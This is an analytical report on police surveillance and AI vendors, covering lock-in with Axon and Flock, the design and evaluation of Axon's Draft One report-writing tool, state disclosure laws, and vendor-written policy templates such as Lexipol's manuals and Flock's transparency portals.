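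The problem is more basic in gunshot detection, where a supplier may claim the underlying data as well. According to Joh's 2017 article, ShotSpotter regarded its records of gunfire as company property. A city that left without them might be unable to tell whether a new supplier's sensors worked better than the old ones. This could be a reason to stay, but that is an inference from ShotSpotter's claim of ownership, and the company's terms may have changed since.

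### How Axon and Flock fell out

An agency can also face new costs when two of its suppliers quarrel. Axon invested early in Flock, and for years the companies shared data at no charge to joint customers. Flock's software analysed footage from Axon's patrol-car cameras, and police could send Flock's plate reads straight to Evidence.com.

In January 2025 Langley announced that Axon was ending its partnership with Flock Safety. Flock's *Axon Plans to Sever APIs With Flock* (2025) quotes Axon as writing that being open and collaborative was "no longer in Axon's best interests". Axon would support no new joint customers from July 24, and Langley didn't know how much support existing ones would keep. This is Flock's account. Stanley and Yu describe accusatory letters from both chief executives as each company moved into the other's business.

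It's hard to say how much this hurt the police. In his first letter, Langley described the data link as one "that law enforcement depends upon". Four weeks later, in Flock Safety's *What Does "Open" Really Mean?* (2025), he wrote that the breakup meant "basically nothing to our customers", because Flock would share its own core data with any system for free. But Flock can open only its own system. If Evidence.com stopped accepting Flock's plate reads, officers would have to transfer that evidence some other way, or the department could buy its plate readers from Axon. Langley also admitted that the earlier partnership had been exclusive and favoured Axon's customers, so some agencies may have gained from its end.

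### Software that learns an agency's preferences

AI tools that adapt to each agency could create a new obstacle to changing suppliers. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes Customized Rules, a feature Axon is building for Draft One. The software compares AI drafts with the reports officers filed and looks for recurring edits, such as a preferred term or layout, to turn into rules. It keeps only rules that appear in more than 60% of an agency's pairs of drafts and reports. It deletes its working copies within six hours but keeps the final rules so that later drafts need less editing.

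Axon also plans to review these rules to improve its product. An agency can opt out of the review and still get customised drafts, or its administrator can turn off the customisation.

The document doesn't describe a way to move the rules to another supplier. If an agency can't export them, its officers will have to make the same corrections again in a rival's tool. For now, this extra work seems small. The rules cover only style and formatting, an administrator could probably write down the important ones in an afternoon, and a rival's model could learn many of them from the agency's finished reports. The work would grow if such a feature began to learn preferences that nobody in the agency had written down, such as how much detail local prosecutors expect for each type of crime.

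### When a supplier buys its rival

A supplier can charge up to R + C/n, so it can charge more when its cheapest rival disappears. Three local governments accuse Axon of eliminating such a rival in May 2018 by buying Vievu, its closest competitor in body cameras. Vievu had bid $6.4 million for New York City's contract, against Axon's $17 million. The city's police had chosen Vievu, but the purchase made them an Axon customer.

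The governments (Baltimore, Howell Township in New Jersey, and Augusta, Maine) say that they and other buyers overpaid as a result. Axon's average price for a body camera fell to $169 in 2017, when it still had to compete with Vievu, and rose to $490 by 2022. *In Re Axon VieVu Antitrust Litigation*, a page by Baltimore's law firm, Cohen Milstein, takes these figures from Axon's financial filings. According to the complaint, the yearly fee for the evidence software also nearly doubled, from $243 in 2017 to $468 in 2020.

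One would expect price rises of that size if customers had few alternatives and high switching costs. But newer cameras may also have cost more because they did more, and the average price doesn't show how much of the rise came from lock-in and how much from the loss of a competitor.

No court has decided whether the purchase was illegal. The Federal Trade Commission challenged it in January 2020 but dropped the case in October 2023, after years of litigation over the commission's constitutional powers had made a timely result unlikely. In January 2025 Kirsch dismissed the governments' claims about Tasers but let them seek damages over body cameras. That May, the governments told the court they had fixed the flaws in their request to make Axon sell Vievu, according to Law360's *TOWNSHIP OF HOWELL, MONMOUTH COUNTY, NEW JERSEY v. AXON ENTERPRISE, INC* (2025).

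The case was still pending when Axon (2026) reported its results for the first quarter of 2026. The company denies all the allegations and says Vievu was insolvent when Axon bought it. If so, Vievu might have stopped competing even without the purchase. In a separate antitrust suit, *GovernmentGPT Incorporated v. Axon Enterprise Incorporated, et al* (2025), a federal court in Arizona granted Axon's motion to dismiss.

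### Cities that switched

Many agencies have left a supplier despite these obstacles. Fortune (2026) reported in March that at least 30 cities had cancelled contracts with Flock since the start of 2025, amid concerns about privacy and federal access to data. 404 Media's *Cities Are Ditching Flock, Immediately Replacing It With Axon License Plate Readers* found that a handful of cities had immediately bought equivalent systems from Axon.

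Fresno, California, followed on December 3, 2026, after residents had campaigned against Flock for almost a year. Its council unanimously approved a five-year, $26.6 million agreement with Axon, with an option to renew for five more. Morano (2026) reports in *Axon cameras in Fresno replace Flock, despite outcry from residents* that the deal includes 88 plate readers and a new AI bundle, one part of which handles non-emergency calls. The readers will replace Flock's by February. Fresno will probably also need a new public page about its plate readers, because Flock hosts the current one (KMJ, *Fresno’s New Flock Transparency Page is Hosted by the Company*, 2026).

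These cases show that plate readers are fairly easy to replace. Agencies often delete plate reads after about a month, so there is little old data to move. But Fresno already used Axon's evidence system and Fusus, and the Douglas County sheriff already used Axon's cameras and Tasers. Denver gave its plate-reader contract to Axon, which already supplied its body cameras. These existing relationships would have made the move easier. Moving years of body-camera footage out of Axon's system would be a much harder test of lock-in, and none of these agencies had to do that.

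Changing supplier did not necessarily change the rules. Denver is the clearest case in which new rules accompanied the change. Its mayor, Mike Johnston, said that the new contract would bar sharing the city's data with federal authorities and limit how long the data is stored. Axios' *Denver cuts ties with Flock* (2026) reported that other police agencies in Colorado will get access only if they accept Denver's standards. The new contract gave the city an opportunity to set these rules, which did not come from any difference between the two companies' cameras.

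Douglas County said it was switching partly for better control of its data. It is also expanding from 50 plate readers to 100 under a ten-year contract worth nearly $23 million. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, doubts that such switches protect privacy. In *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, Schneier (2026) quotes with approval an article reporting that Axon's cameras can also collect personal details well beyond plate numbers. A Republican senator, Hawley (2026), wrote to Axon in September, a week after writing to Flock, to investigate how it collects, keeps and shares data from its cameras.

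### From lock-in to policy

Under the switching condition, lock-in could also affect an agency's rules. The department in the example pays $1 million a year but would stay at any price up to $1.09 million. Instead of charging the extra $90,000, its supplier could insist on a contract term or default setting that the department dislikes. The department would probably accept this if avoiding it is worth less than $90,000 a year. A supplier that has already raised its price to the limit can't do this, because any further burden would make leaving worthwhile.

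Joh and Joo (2021) accept that a platform combining many police tools is useful. But in *The Harms of Police Surveillance Technology Monopolies*, they argue that a company that dominated the market for such platforms would "effectively control the design, access, and availability" of many kinds of surveillance technology. It could then determine matters that elected officials ought to decide, even without asking anyone to change a written policy.

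The evidence that lock-in gives suppliers power over policy is thinner than the evidence for lock-in itself. The best comes from Johnson and colleagues' interviews with city employees, six of whom had struggled to turn off AI features in software their cities couldn't do without. In the Palantir and Flock disputes, companies restricted what customers could do with their data, and the Vievu case is mostly about prices. No supplier in these cases threatened to cut off a police department unless it changed its use policy. Suppliers also have reasons to hold back, since other customers would notice. Dozens of cities left Flock over privacy and data sharing, though they were able to buy plate readers elsewhere. If lock-in does give suppliers power over policy, that power is likely to be greatest in evidence storage, where leaving is hardest.

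Fresno's council has kept some control over its new readers, which can't be turned on until it votes on an ordinance about their use. Two councilmembers are revising the ordinance with residents. But the city has already agreed to pay for the readers, and a strict ordinance could make them less useful. One of the two councilmembers, Mike Karbassi, has said he would not take away a tool that police use to solve violent crimes.

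## Product design as policy: AI-written police reports

Report-writing software usually comes with settings the supplier has already filled in, so officers can start using AI to write reports on a given type of crime before anyone in the agency has decided that they should. Fresno's new plate readers, by contrast, will stay off until the council votes on rules for their use.

An agency can change a default, but only if someone notices it and knows enough to choose differently. Roughly three-quarters of US law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers and therefore very few IT specialists, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Leaving a setting out gives the supplier more power than a default does, because even an agency that knows what it wants can't choose it.

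The design of Axon's Draft One, an AI tool that drafts police reports, matters because a police report is often the only official record of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) describes how police reports affect decisions about whether police had legal grounds to act and whether a defendant stays in jail before trial, as well as plea bargaining.

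### From recording to signature

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes a process that starts when an officer stops recording. The body camera uploads its audio, software transcribes it, and about five minutes later the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings to use, then enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether police made an arrest.

Those answers determine whether Draft One will generate a draft. By default, it won't if the charge is a felony or police made an arrest. An agency can lift either block, or add blocks for any of twelve incident types, including domestic disputes and sexual offences. The software relies on the officer's own description, so an officer whose request is blocked could enter a lesser charge and try again. The audit trail records both attempts, but a supervisor would have to check it to notice.

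A language model, which in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4, then turns the transcript into a narrative. An Axon executive told prosecutors in a webinar that the company turned off the model's "creativity" and added a "law enforcement layer" of instructions about what a good report includes. Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, objects that the public can't read these instructions, which could in principle make the model present an officer's conduct as lawful. Stanley offers no evidence that they do. An agency can choose the date format and whether drafts use the first person, but it can't see or change the underlying instructions from the settings page.

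The model uses only audio, so Axon advises officers to say aloud what they see and repeat what people tell them. The software therefore also affects how police talk on the street. An officer could use this narration to put a self-serving account on the recording. Stephen Redfearn, the police chief of Boulder, Colorado, addressed a related worry about bias. He told the US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) that if an officer says someone seems drunk, the video will either support or undercut the remark.

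Before the model writes the draft, officers can also type or dictate details that the camera missed. Draft One does not keep these notes; it logs only that the officer added some.

Where the transcript lacks a fact, the model leaves a bracketed blank, which the officer must fill in or delete before submitting the report. An agency can turn on two more checks. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a line about a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, although moving words counts as changing them.

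Finally, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report and would testify to its accuracy. Axon's log records this signature. The report itself mentions AI only if the agency adds a header or footer, which an officer can delete before submitting.

| Policy question | Default in May 2026 | What an agency can change |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases may officers draft with AI? | No felonies or arrests | Allow or block by charge, arrest and incident type |
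| How much must officers edit? | No minimum | Require or recommend changes to 10–40% of the words |
| Does the report disclose the use of AI? | No automatic text | Add a header or footer |
| Does the agency keep the AI's first draft? | No | Keep it |
| What does the log record about drafting? | Requests and signatures | Nothing |

Axon also set a default that lets people in a newly created role use Draft One and read transcripts, but not watch the footage unless an administrator allows it. This could make errors harder to catch. But Stanley would prefer that officers give their own account before seeing any footage, because video can overwrite their memory. An AI draft creates the same problem, since the officer reads a version of the recording before writing anything.

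### The missing first draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published an investigation of Draft One in July 2025. It had sent public-records requests to dozens of agencies and received police reports, emails, contracts, policies, screenshots of settings and audit logs, which it read alongside Axon's manuals. The EFF's main finding was that Draft One did not save its drafts. Officers who used another company's records system copied the finished text into that system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the browser tab. If the final report contained a false statement, nobody could tell later whether the officer or the AI had written it.

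Axon's senior product manager for generative AI said in a recorded discussion that Axon had deliberately built Draft One not to store the original draft, to spare police and prosecutors any more "disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody requires officers to keep every version they type. After the investigation, a spokesperson told Ars Technica that the design mirrored existing practice, in which police save only the final, approved report (*Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*).

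The comparison works for an officer's own revisions but less well for the first draft, which the AI wrote and which may contain errors the officer never notices. American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the defendant, and Stanley points out that this duty might extend to AI drafts. Axon settled the question in practice by deleting the drafts, without waiting for a court to rule.

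Many departments might have made the same choice, and the product manager presented it as a service to them. But a department that wanted to keep the drafts would have had to find its own way to copy each one.

EFF also found that the logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but that a department could not produce a list of all its AI-assisted reports from them. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that such reports were "not searchable". The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required officers to disclose their use of Draft One in the report text and could search for the name.

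In Frederick, Colorado, a journalist's request in August 2024 revealed that Axon knew more about the police department's use of AI than the department did. An Axon representative first said there was no filter for AI-written reports because this "wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy". The representative then wrote that Axon tracked these reports internally and exported the list.

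EFF concludes that Axon designed Draft One to avoid audits. The product manager's explanation supports that conclusion about the drafts, but the Frederick emails suggest that Axon hadn't given much thought to department-wide lists. Axon soon added them, announcing in its newsletter for the third quarter of 2025 that customers could run usage reports themselves, partly to "identify champions" among their officers (Axon, 2025).

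### What agencies did with the settings

The default block on felonies and arrests seems to have had little effect. By 2024, Axon executives were saying publicly that prosecutors and police were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most agencies using Draft One used it for all incidents. Stanley quotes these remarks as a warning. Axon sells the product and had reason to make wide use sound normal, but the remarks also show that agencies override a default when they want more from a product.

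Some agencies made the decision with care. Oklahoma City's police met with a federal prosecutor and the district attorneys of the four counties they cover. About half liked Draft One, and the rest wanted to see how it fared in court, so the department limited it to minor incidents without arrests. Boulder also began with minor incidents but extended Draft One to all incidents, including a sexual assault case, after district attorneys praised the reports. Redfearn promised monthly audits comparing reports with footage. Palm Beach County set a stricter limit than Axon's default, allowing Draft One only where there was no criminal charge.

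Agencies were less keen on settings that added work or drew attention to the AI. Axon's chief executive said most agencies would not use the absurd sentences. Frederick switched off the automatic disclosure, according to the public records guide EFF published with its investigation. The police in Campbell, California, kept a disclosure footer, though state law exempts police reports from public release.

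A missing feature can also delay a rule, as it did in Campbell. The Santa Clara County district attorney had suggested that police disclose each use of Draft One, but Campbell's police department introduced the software before Axon's engineers had finished the disclosure feature. The department could have told officers to type the disclosure themselves, but did not.

### Does it save time?

Axon promotes Draft One mainly on speed, but the time savings it claims have fallen. When it launched the product in 2024, it published a testimonial from an agency that had seen "an 82% decrease in time spent writing reports", as Police Magazine reported. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?* identifies the agency as the Fort Collins, Colorado, police department. Axon (2025) later put the same department's time savings at 67%. By October 2026, Axon's website claimed that Draft One could halve report-writing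 time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

Axon also claimed in 2025 that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes over more than 100,000 reports, or about 22 minutes each. It cites a survey that asks users whether they saved time and trials that police departments ran themselves. Officers can easily misjudge how long a report would have taken without the software, and a department that has chosen a product may want its trial to succeed.

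In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) report the first randomised trial, which they ran with police in Manchester, New Hampshire. After excluding officers who opted out, they randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual. The two groups wrote 755 reports. The researchers registered their analysis in advance and used the records system to time each report from opening to submission.

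The researchers found no significant difference. In their main analysis, reports with AI took 30 minutes less on average, but the standard error was 40 minutes, so this could easily be chance. Some reports stayed open for many hours, which made the averages unstable. When the researchers left out reports that took over four hours, the AI group was 2 minutes slower than the other group, which averaged 51 minutes. The standard error in that analysis implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6 minutes saved to 10 minutes lost. The trial could therefore have missed a saving of a few minutes per report, but a saving of 22 minutes is hard to reconcile with its results. A separate comparison using a year of data and 6,084 reports also found no significant effect.

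Adams and colleagues suggest two reasons. Officers already used templates for common incidents, and much of the work in a report is entering names, property and evidence into separate fields, which Draft One did not do. Axon's testimonials may describe only the narrative, in which case they could be accurate but provide little evidence about an officer's whole shift.

One department is a small basis for a general conclusion, and Adams told KQED that the result concerned "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, so a newer model's drafts would probably need fewer corrections, but that alone wouldn't remove the data entry.

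Later evidence does little to support Axon's case. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, ran a three-month trial and also found no meaningful time saving, according to EFF. Their deputy chief explained that officers had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* examines a different AI tool, used in England to write witness statements from police interviews with victims of domestic abuse. The evaluation found that the tool's statements were harder to read than those officers wrote. Adams, quoted by the ACLU in 2026, said the same evaluation found that the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

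*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) reports a more favourable result from a test that the drafting system's own developers ran with police. The result again relies on users' estimates. Officers estimated that the system saved them 21.93 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual time. In Adams's view, no independent evaluation supports what vendors tell police departments.

### Are the reports any better?

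A tool that saves no time could still be worth buying if it improved the reports. To test whether its tool did, Axon had 24 outside experts each review ten narratives without knowing which ones Draft One had helped to write. Each narrative got two reviews, so the study covered about 120. Axon announced that Draft One matched or beat officers working alone on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, but these five criteria did not include accuracy.

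A later study by Adams et al. did include accuracy ratings. They gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them AI-assisted, to 92 police supervisors who had been approving reports for an average of about 22 years. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th. Their ratings of overall quality showed no reliable difference, and they would have approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

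The accuracy finding is worrying but not firm. Its p-value is 0.038, and when researchers test six measures, one result of that size can easily occur by chance. The study also reports that all six measures went against the AI. If the measures were independent, all six would point the same way by chance only about 3% of the time, but they probably aren't independent, because the same supervisor scored them all. The sample of 20 AI reports is also small.

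The supervisors also tried to identify the AI-assisted reports and did no better than chance. If experienced reviewers can't recognise AI writing, a prosecutor or defence lawyer probably won't know that a report used AI unless the police tell them.

### Prosecutors set conditions

In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told the county's police agencies that it would not accept any report narrative produced with the help of AI. Daniel Clark, the office's deputy chief, objected in a memo that Draft One made errors "both large and small" and did not track its error rate or how many mistakes officers had corrected. The office said it was refusing the reports for now and hoped the products would become reliable.

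Prosecutors don't buy police departments' software, but a report they won't accept is of little use in a criminal case. King County's prosecutors could therefore set a rule for every police agency that brings them cases, whatever the agencies' contracts or settings allowed. Oklahoma City's prosecutors had a similar effect just by advising caution. According to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026), the prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit, also urged caution in September 2026, as a small but growing number of Michigan departments adopted AI report-writing tools.

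### Utah and California write the rules into law

Utah was the first state to require disclosure, under SB 180, which took effect on May 7, 2025. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah lawmaker wants police to disclose when they use artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the bill passed its first Senate committee unanimously. A police report or other law enforcement record that generative AI helped to create must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. Under the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), every agency must also have a policy that lists which AI tools its staff may use and for what purposes. The law does not require agencies to keep drafts.

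California went further with SB 524. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Such a report must name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify its facts. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI used.

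The AI's drafts do not count as the officer's statement. This seems to protect officers from lawyers who would present the AI's mistakes as the officer's own earlier account.

The California Public Defenders Association, which sponsored the bill, argued that Draft One could already do everything the bill required and that agencies would only need to adjust its settings. The association was wrong about the bill's requirement for a report's first draft, and EFF, which also supported the bill, had pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it.

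Police groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The Peace Officers Research Association of California warned that the disclosure would make honest reports look unreliable, that storing drafts would cost money, and that officers could accidentally break the law by using a spell-checker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) recorded these objections in July 2025, along with opposition from the state's police chiefs. The worry about spell-checkers seems misplaced, because the bill's definition covered only software that drafts narratives. The cost looks modest, at possibly more than $150,000 across some 600 agencies, according to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025).

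Lawmakers then made concessions, allowing the disclosure to appear once in the text instead of on every page and dropping a requirement to record who had changed a report. By September, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 524* (2025) listed only two opponents, both sheriffs' offices.

Axon is not listed as a supporter or opponent of the bill, but it could still have lobbied, since firms can do so without taking a public position. A late change suited vendors. In July the committee had proposed barring them from using police data except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. The final law also lets them access data their AI has processed, in order to improve accuracy or refine their systems. The legislative analyses do not name anyone who asked for this change.

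Axon changed the product within months. According to its guide, a feature planned for December 2025 lets agencies keep the original AI draft, in support of new legislation. American agencies outside California can use it too. The speed of the change suggests that keeping drafts was never technically difficult.

The new setting is off by default because, Axon says, agencies should update their record-retention policies before they start storing drafts. That is sensible in most states, but a California police department that relied on Axon's defaults would break the law because it would keep no first draft. Its reports would also lack the required sentence unless the department added it another way, since even Axon's standard footer uses different words.

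In Axon's evidence system, an agency can delete drafts along with the recordings or keep them indefinitely. California requires agencies to keep drafts as long as the report, which may have to be kept longer than the footage, so deleting drafts with the recordings could break the law. Axon warns agencies about this in the guide, but they still have to choose the right setting.

### When the prosecutor becomes a customer

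In Clackamas County, Oregon, the district attorney's office also planned to buy AI from Axon. On April 9, 2026, the county commissioners were due to vote on upgrading the office's five-year, $650,000 contract to a ten-year, $2 million one. The new package, Justice Premier Plus, includes tools that search and summarise evidence, such as Brief One. Bartholomew (2026), in *Clackamas County District Attorney’s office looks to spend on new AI tools*, reported that the item was on the consent agenda, so the commissioners did not plan to discuss it before voting.

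According to the papers for the vote, most of the office's evidence came from the county sheriff, who already used Axon. That is a practical reason to choose the same supplier, but it also shows how one agency's purchase can influence another's. The sheriff's office told Bartholomew that its contract gave it access to Draft One but that it was not using the program at the time.

If the sheriff starts using Draft One, the district attorney will have to decide whether to accept its reports. An office that relies on Axon's AI for its own work may find it awkward to refuse police reports drafted with it, though there is no evidence that this has happened in Clackamas or elsewhere.

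Axon has approached King County's prosecutors about the same package, and as of April they had not decided whether to buy it. Clark is comfortable with AI that searches jail calls for the word "gun", because a person can listen to the call and check whether the speaker said "gum". Clark is more worried about software that suggests whom to charge or drafts an opening argument, and wants clear rules on how prosecutors may use AI summaries.

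## Who drafts the rules for police use of the products

A police department can override a product's default settings in its own use policy, if it has one. Many departments base that policy on text written by the product's maker, a company that specialises in police manuals, a government office or another department.

### Templates and borrowed wording

Flock Safety offers a fill-in-the-blank policy template for licence-plate readers in California, where a state law, SB 34, requires operators to have a policy. Flock lists six subjects for the policy to cover, including training, data sharing and how long to keep plate reads. The customer adds its own name, the person in charge and the agencies that will receive data. Flock has already written most of the rest. Under the template, Flock gives users their first training and deletes plate reads after 30 days. The template also describes a data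 breach as "very unlikely", which is a supplier's opinion of its own security and an odd statement for a public body to adopt as policy.

Web searches for two of the template's phrases found no police policy that copies it. The searches could easily have missed a copy in a scanned council document. Flock may also have written the template with other customers in mind. It assigns refresher training to an "assistant director" and has a blank for the police department that can search the data, which would suit a campus or a residents' association better than a police force.

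Axon's *AI Era Plan Newsletter Q4 2025* (2025) says the company worked with a firm called TacLogix on a guide to the questions agencies should consider when they write an AI policy. No adopted policy on body cameras or AI-written reports has been found to match an Axon text.

Matching wording doesn't always show who wrote a policy. The Flagstaff, Arizona, Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025) and the Fair Oaks Ranch, Texas, Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader (ALPR)* (2025) share several phrases in their opening clauses. Both departments use Flock's cameras, so Flock is one possible source, but both could also have borrowed the wording from a third department or a commercial manual.

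The wording of a policy can even come from another state's statute. In Rhode Island, Providence Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers* makes an administrator responsible for monitoring the system "to ensure the security of the information and compliance with applicable privacy laws". The same words appear in Flock's list of what a California policy must cover, and they come from California's law. They presumably reached Providence through a template or another department's policy. Providence also has a rule based on its own ordinance, which outside agencies must agree in writing to follow before they get access.

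### Lexipol's manuals

The author is easier to identify in Vallejo, California. The Vallejo Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2021) carries the copyright notice of Lexipol, a company that sells policy manuals to police. When nearby San Rafael was considering Flock cameras, a report to its council, *Automated License Plate Readers* (2023), cited the city's own "Lexipol Policy 426", which has the same number as Vallejo's policy and would govern how San Rafael used the cameras.

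Ingrid Eagly and Joanna Schwartz, law professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first detailed study of Lexipol. For *Lexipol* (2018), they requested manuals and correspondence from California's 200 largest police and sheriff's departments and found that 83% were customers. Among the departments with fewer than 100 officers that replied, the figure was 95%. Their second article, *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform* (2022), reports that Lexipol was by then writing policies and training for more than 3,500 agencies, about a fifth of those in the country.

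Lexipol's lawyers and former police officers maintain a national manual and adapt it to each state's laws. They read court rulings, new statutes, news coverage, customers' comments and reports by groups as different as the Justice Department and the ACLU. Each agency then edits its state's version and adopts it. When the law changes, Lexipol sends new wording, which the agency can add to its manual with a click.

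Eagly and Schwartz object mainly to Lexipol's aim. Reformers since the 1960s have wanted written policies to limit officers' discretion, whereas Lexipol markets its manuals as protection against lawsuits. The two aims are often compatible, since an officer who behaves well gives people less reason to sue. They conflict when a department considers a rule stricter than the law, because an officer could break the rule while acting lawfully, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use the violation in court.

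In 2017, Bruce Praet, a co-founder of Lexipol and a lawyer who had defended police in lawsuits, used this argument against a model use-of-force policy from several national police organisations. He advised departments not to adopt parts of it because they used "shall" for officers' duties, where Lexipol often prefers "should". But a strict rule can also prevent the harm that leads to a lawsuit. Eagly and Schwartz point out that after New York's police banned shooting at moving vehicles in 1972, shooting incidents fell by a third within a year, and injuries to officers also fell. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed.

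Eagly and Schwartz also object to Lexipol's secrecy and its use of copyright. Lexipol did not publish the names or qualifications of the people who wrote its policies. In a lawsuit over its Taser policy, Praet testified that many Lexipol staff knew about Tasers but there was "not one person who was the go-to person". Police departments used to copy freely from one another, and Lexipol's vigorous defence of its copyright discourages this. Eagly and Schwartz add that many departments that write their own policies also do so in secret, and they draw no conclusion about whose policies are better.

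Their main examples are about police use of force, not surveillance or AI. If Lexipol is equally cautious about new technology, its policies will require little of police where the law does, as with many AI tools.

Lexipol (2022) complained that Eagly and Schwartz had never contacted it for their second article, though its executives had spoken to them several times for the first. Lexipol's longer reply, *Detailed Response to Indiana Law Journal*, listed changes it had made since the summer of 2020. Officers must now try to calm a situation without violence when time and circumstances permit, and may use neck holds that restrict blood flow only where the law would allow deadly force. The changes, which Eagly and Schwartz had called modest, show that the company can move quickly when its customers face public pressure.

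Lexipol also denies that it makes policy for anyone. Its contract has each agency confirm that it has reviewed, customised and adopted every policy, and names the agency's chief as the "policy maker". This puts the responsibility where the public would expect it and helps protect Lexipol if someone sues over a policy. The company says the average customer modifies 21% of the manual's roughly 2,000 sections, or more than 400 of them, so customers can change the text. But the average doesn't show how many of these edits change a rule and how many only insert a job title.

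### Why a small department would buy one

Writing a manual takes a lot of work, and keeping it current may take more. Lexipol says it reviewed 15,430 pieces of legislation in 2021. The sheriff's department in Calaveras County, California, which had 59 officers, paid less than $9,000 for a year of the service, far less than a lawyer's salary. Eagly and Schwartz accept that Lexipol's customers may well have fuller and more current manuals than those agencies would have written themselves. They also credit Lexipol with finding a way to get written policies into almost 18,000 separate agencies, which reformers had failed to do.

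A department that can't afford its own lawyer can also use a free template from a government agency, which has no product to sell. The California Attorney General's Office's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* has blanks for the agency's name, and the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance's *License Plate Reader Policy Development Template* includes a sample policy. But the department then has to track changes in the law on its own, and Lexipol's customers are paying largely to avoid that work.

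Eagly and Schwartz recommend that nonprofits and scholars write alternative policies that work with Lexipol's software, and that departments treat Lexipol's text as a first draft. Some chiefs already do. The police in Gardena, California, customise the text, and their chief argued at a law school panel that other departments have a duty to do the same, according to AALS's *With Los Angeles as Starting Point, Panel Examines Police Policy Creation*.

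### A public page in Flock's words

Flock's influence on wording is much clearer on the web pages where police departments explain their cameras to residents. Piedmont, California, launched the first of these "transparency portals" in June 2021, according to Flock Safety's *Piedmont Police Department Launches First Of Its Kind ALPR Transparency Portal* (2021). By August 2026, more than 1,500 agencies had one. Langley told police in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) that the portal describes their policy "in your agency's own words".

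The wording of these rules is often Flock's. The company has a demonstration page, Flock Safety's *Transparency Portal*, for an imaginary agency called "Flock Safety - Marketing". The table compares the September 2025 version of that page with the *Transparency Portal* pages of two real agencies, the Palm Springs and Palo Alto police departments, from December 2025.

| Clause | Flock's demonstration | Palm Springs | Palo Alto |
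|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | Cameras capture "objective evidence without compromising on individual privacy" | Same text, plus a sentence on real-time alerts | Rewritten; describes safeguards as consistent with ACLU recommendations |
| Acceptable use | Law enforcement only; the agency owns the data; no sale to others | Same text | Same text, with "third" for "3rd" |
| Prohibited uses | Immigration and traffic enforcement, "harrassment or intimidation", use based solely on a protected class, personal use | Same text, with the same misspelling | Rewritten; immigration enforcement, commercial, personal and non-police use, and anything else that laws or policies prohibit |
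| Access | Users need a valid reason; the system keeps the record indefinitely | Same text | Same text |
| Retention | An impossible number | 30 days | 30 days |

The misspelling of "harassment" is good evidence of a shared origin, because two agencies are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same sentence independently. The misspelling also appears on the Pacific Grove and Watsonville police departments' pages. Flock might have taken the sentence from an early customer, but even then Flock passed it on. In Michigan, the Muskegon Police Department's *Flock Safety* page, on the city's own website, repeats the overview but changes "they have made" the policies public to "we have made".

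Palo Alto's page shows that departments can change the text. Its version isn't obviously stricter, because it no longer mentions harassment or protected groups and relies on other laws and policies to cover them. Flock's standard list at least tells residents plainly that police may not use the cameras for immigration enforcement.

The portal is also only a summary. Supervisors would presumably enforce a separate document, Policy 430, which Palm Springs links to. The match therefore shows that Flock supplied much of the public summary, but not that it wrote the policy. The summary still matters because few residents are likely to read the policy itself.

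Flock can also change the rules for all its customers at once. In the same August announcement, Langley cut the default retention period from 30 days to seven for new customers. Existing customers would keep their "democratically approved" periods. Palm Springs, Palo Alto and Fair Oaks Ranch all kept data for 30 days, which was Flock's default, though each may have weighed the question carefully.

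Flock is also requiring every police customer to adopt two safeguards by the end of 2026: a case code for each search, except in emergencies, and software that flags unusual searches for review. Just over a third of customers had chosen the flagging software when it was optional, so Flock is imposing a stricter rule than most of its customers had adopted. The ACLU called the shorter retention period a possible step in the right direction, but it recommends 48 hours and wants to know how much data police can preserve beyond seven days.

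### Help with councils and residents

In May 2026 Flock held a webinar to teach police how to present its products to elected officials, and later turned the lessons into a guide, *How to Speak to City Councils About Public Safety Technology*. Flock advises police to brief the city manager early, meet council members before the vote and bring a "carefully scripted presentation". If someone calls the cameras mass surveillance, Flock advises police to explain who controls the system and how they audit it rather than argue about the term. It tells them to answer questions about the price by comparing it with the cost of unsolved crime. Police can also book a "council preparation call" with Flock to review an upcoming presentation.

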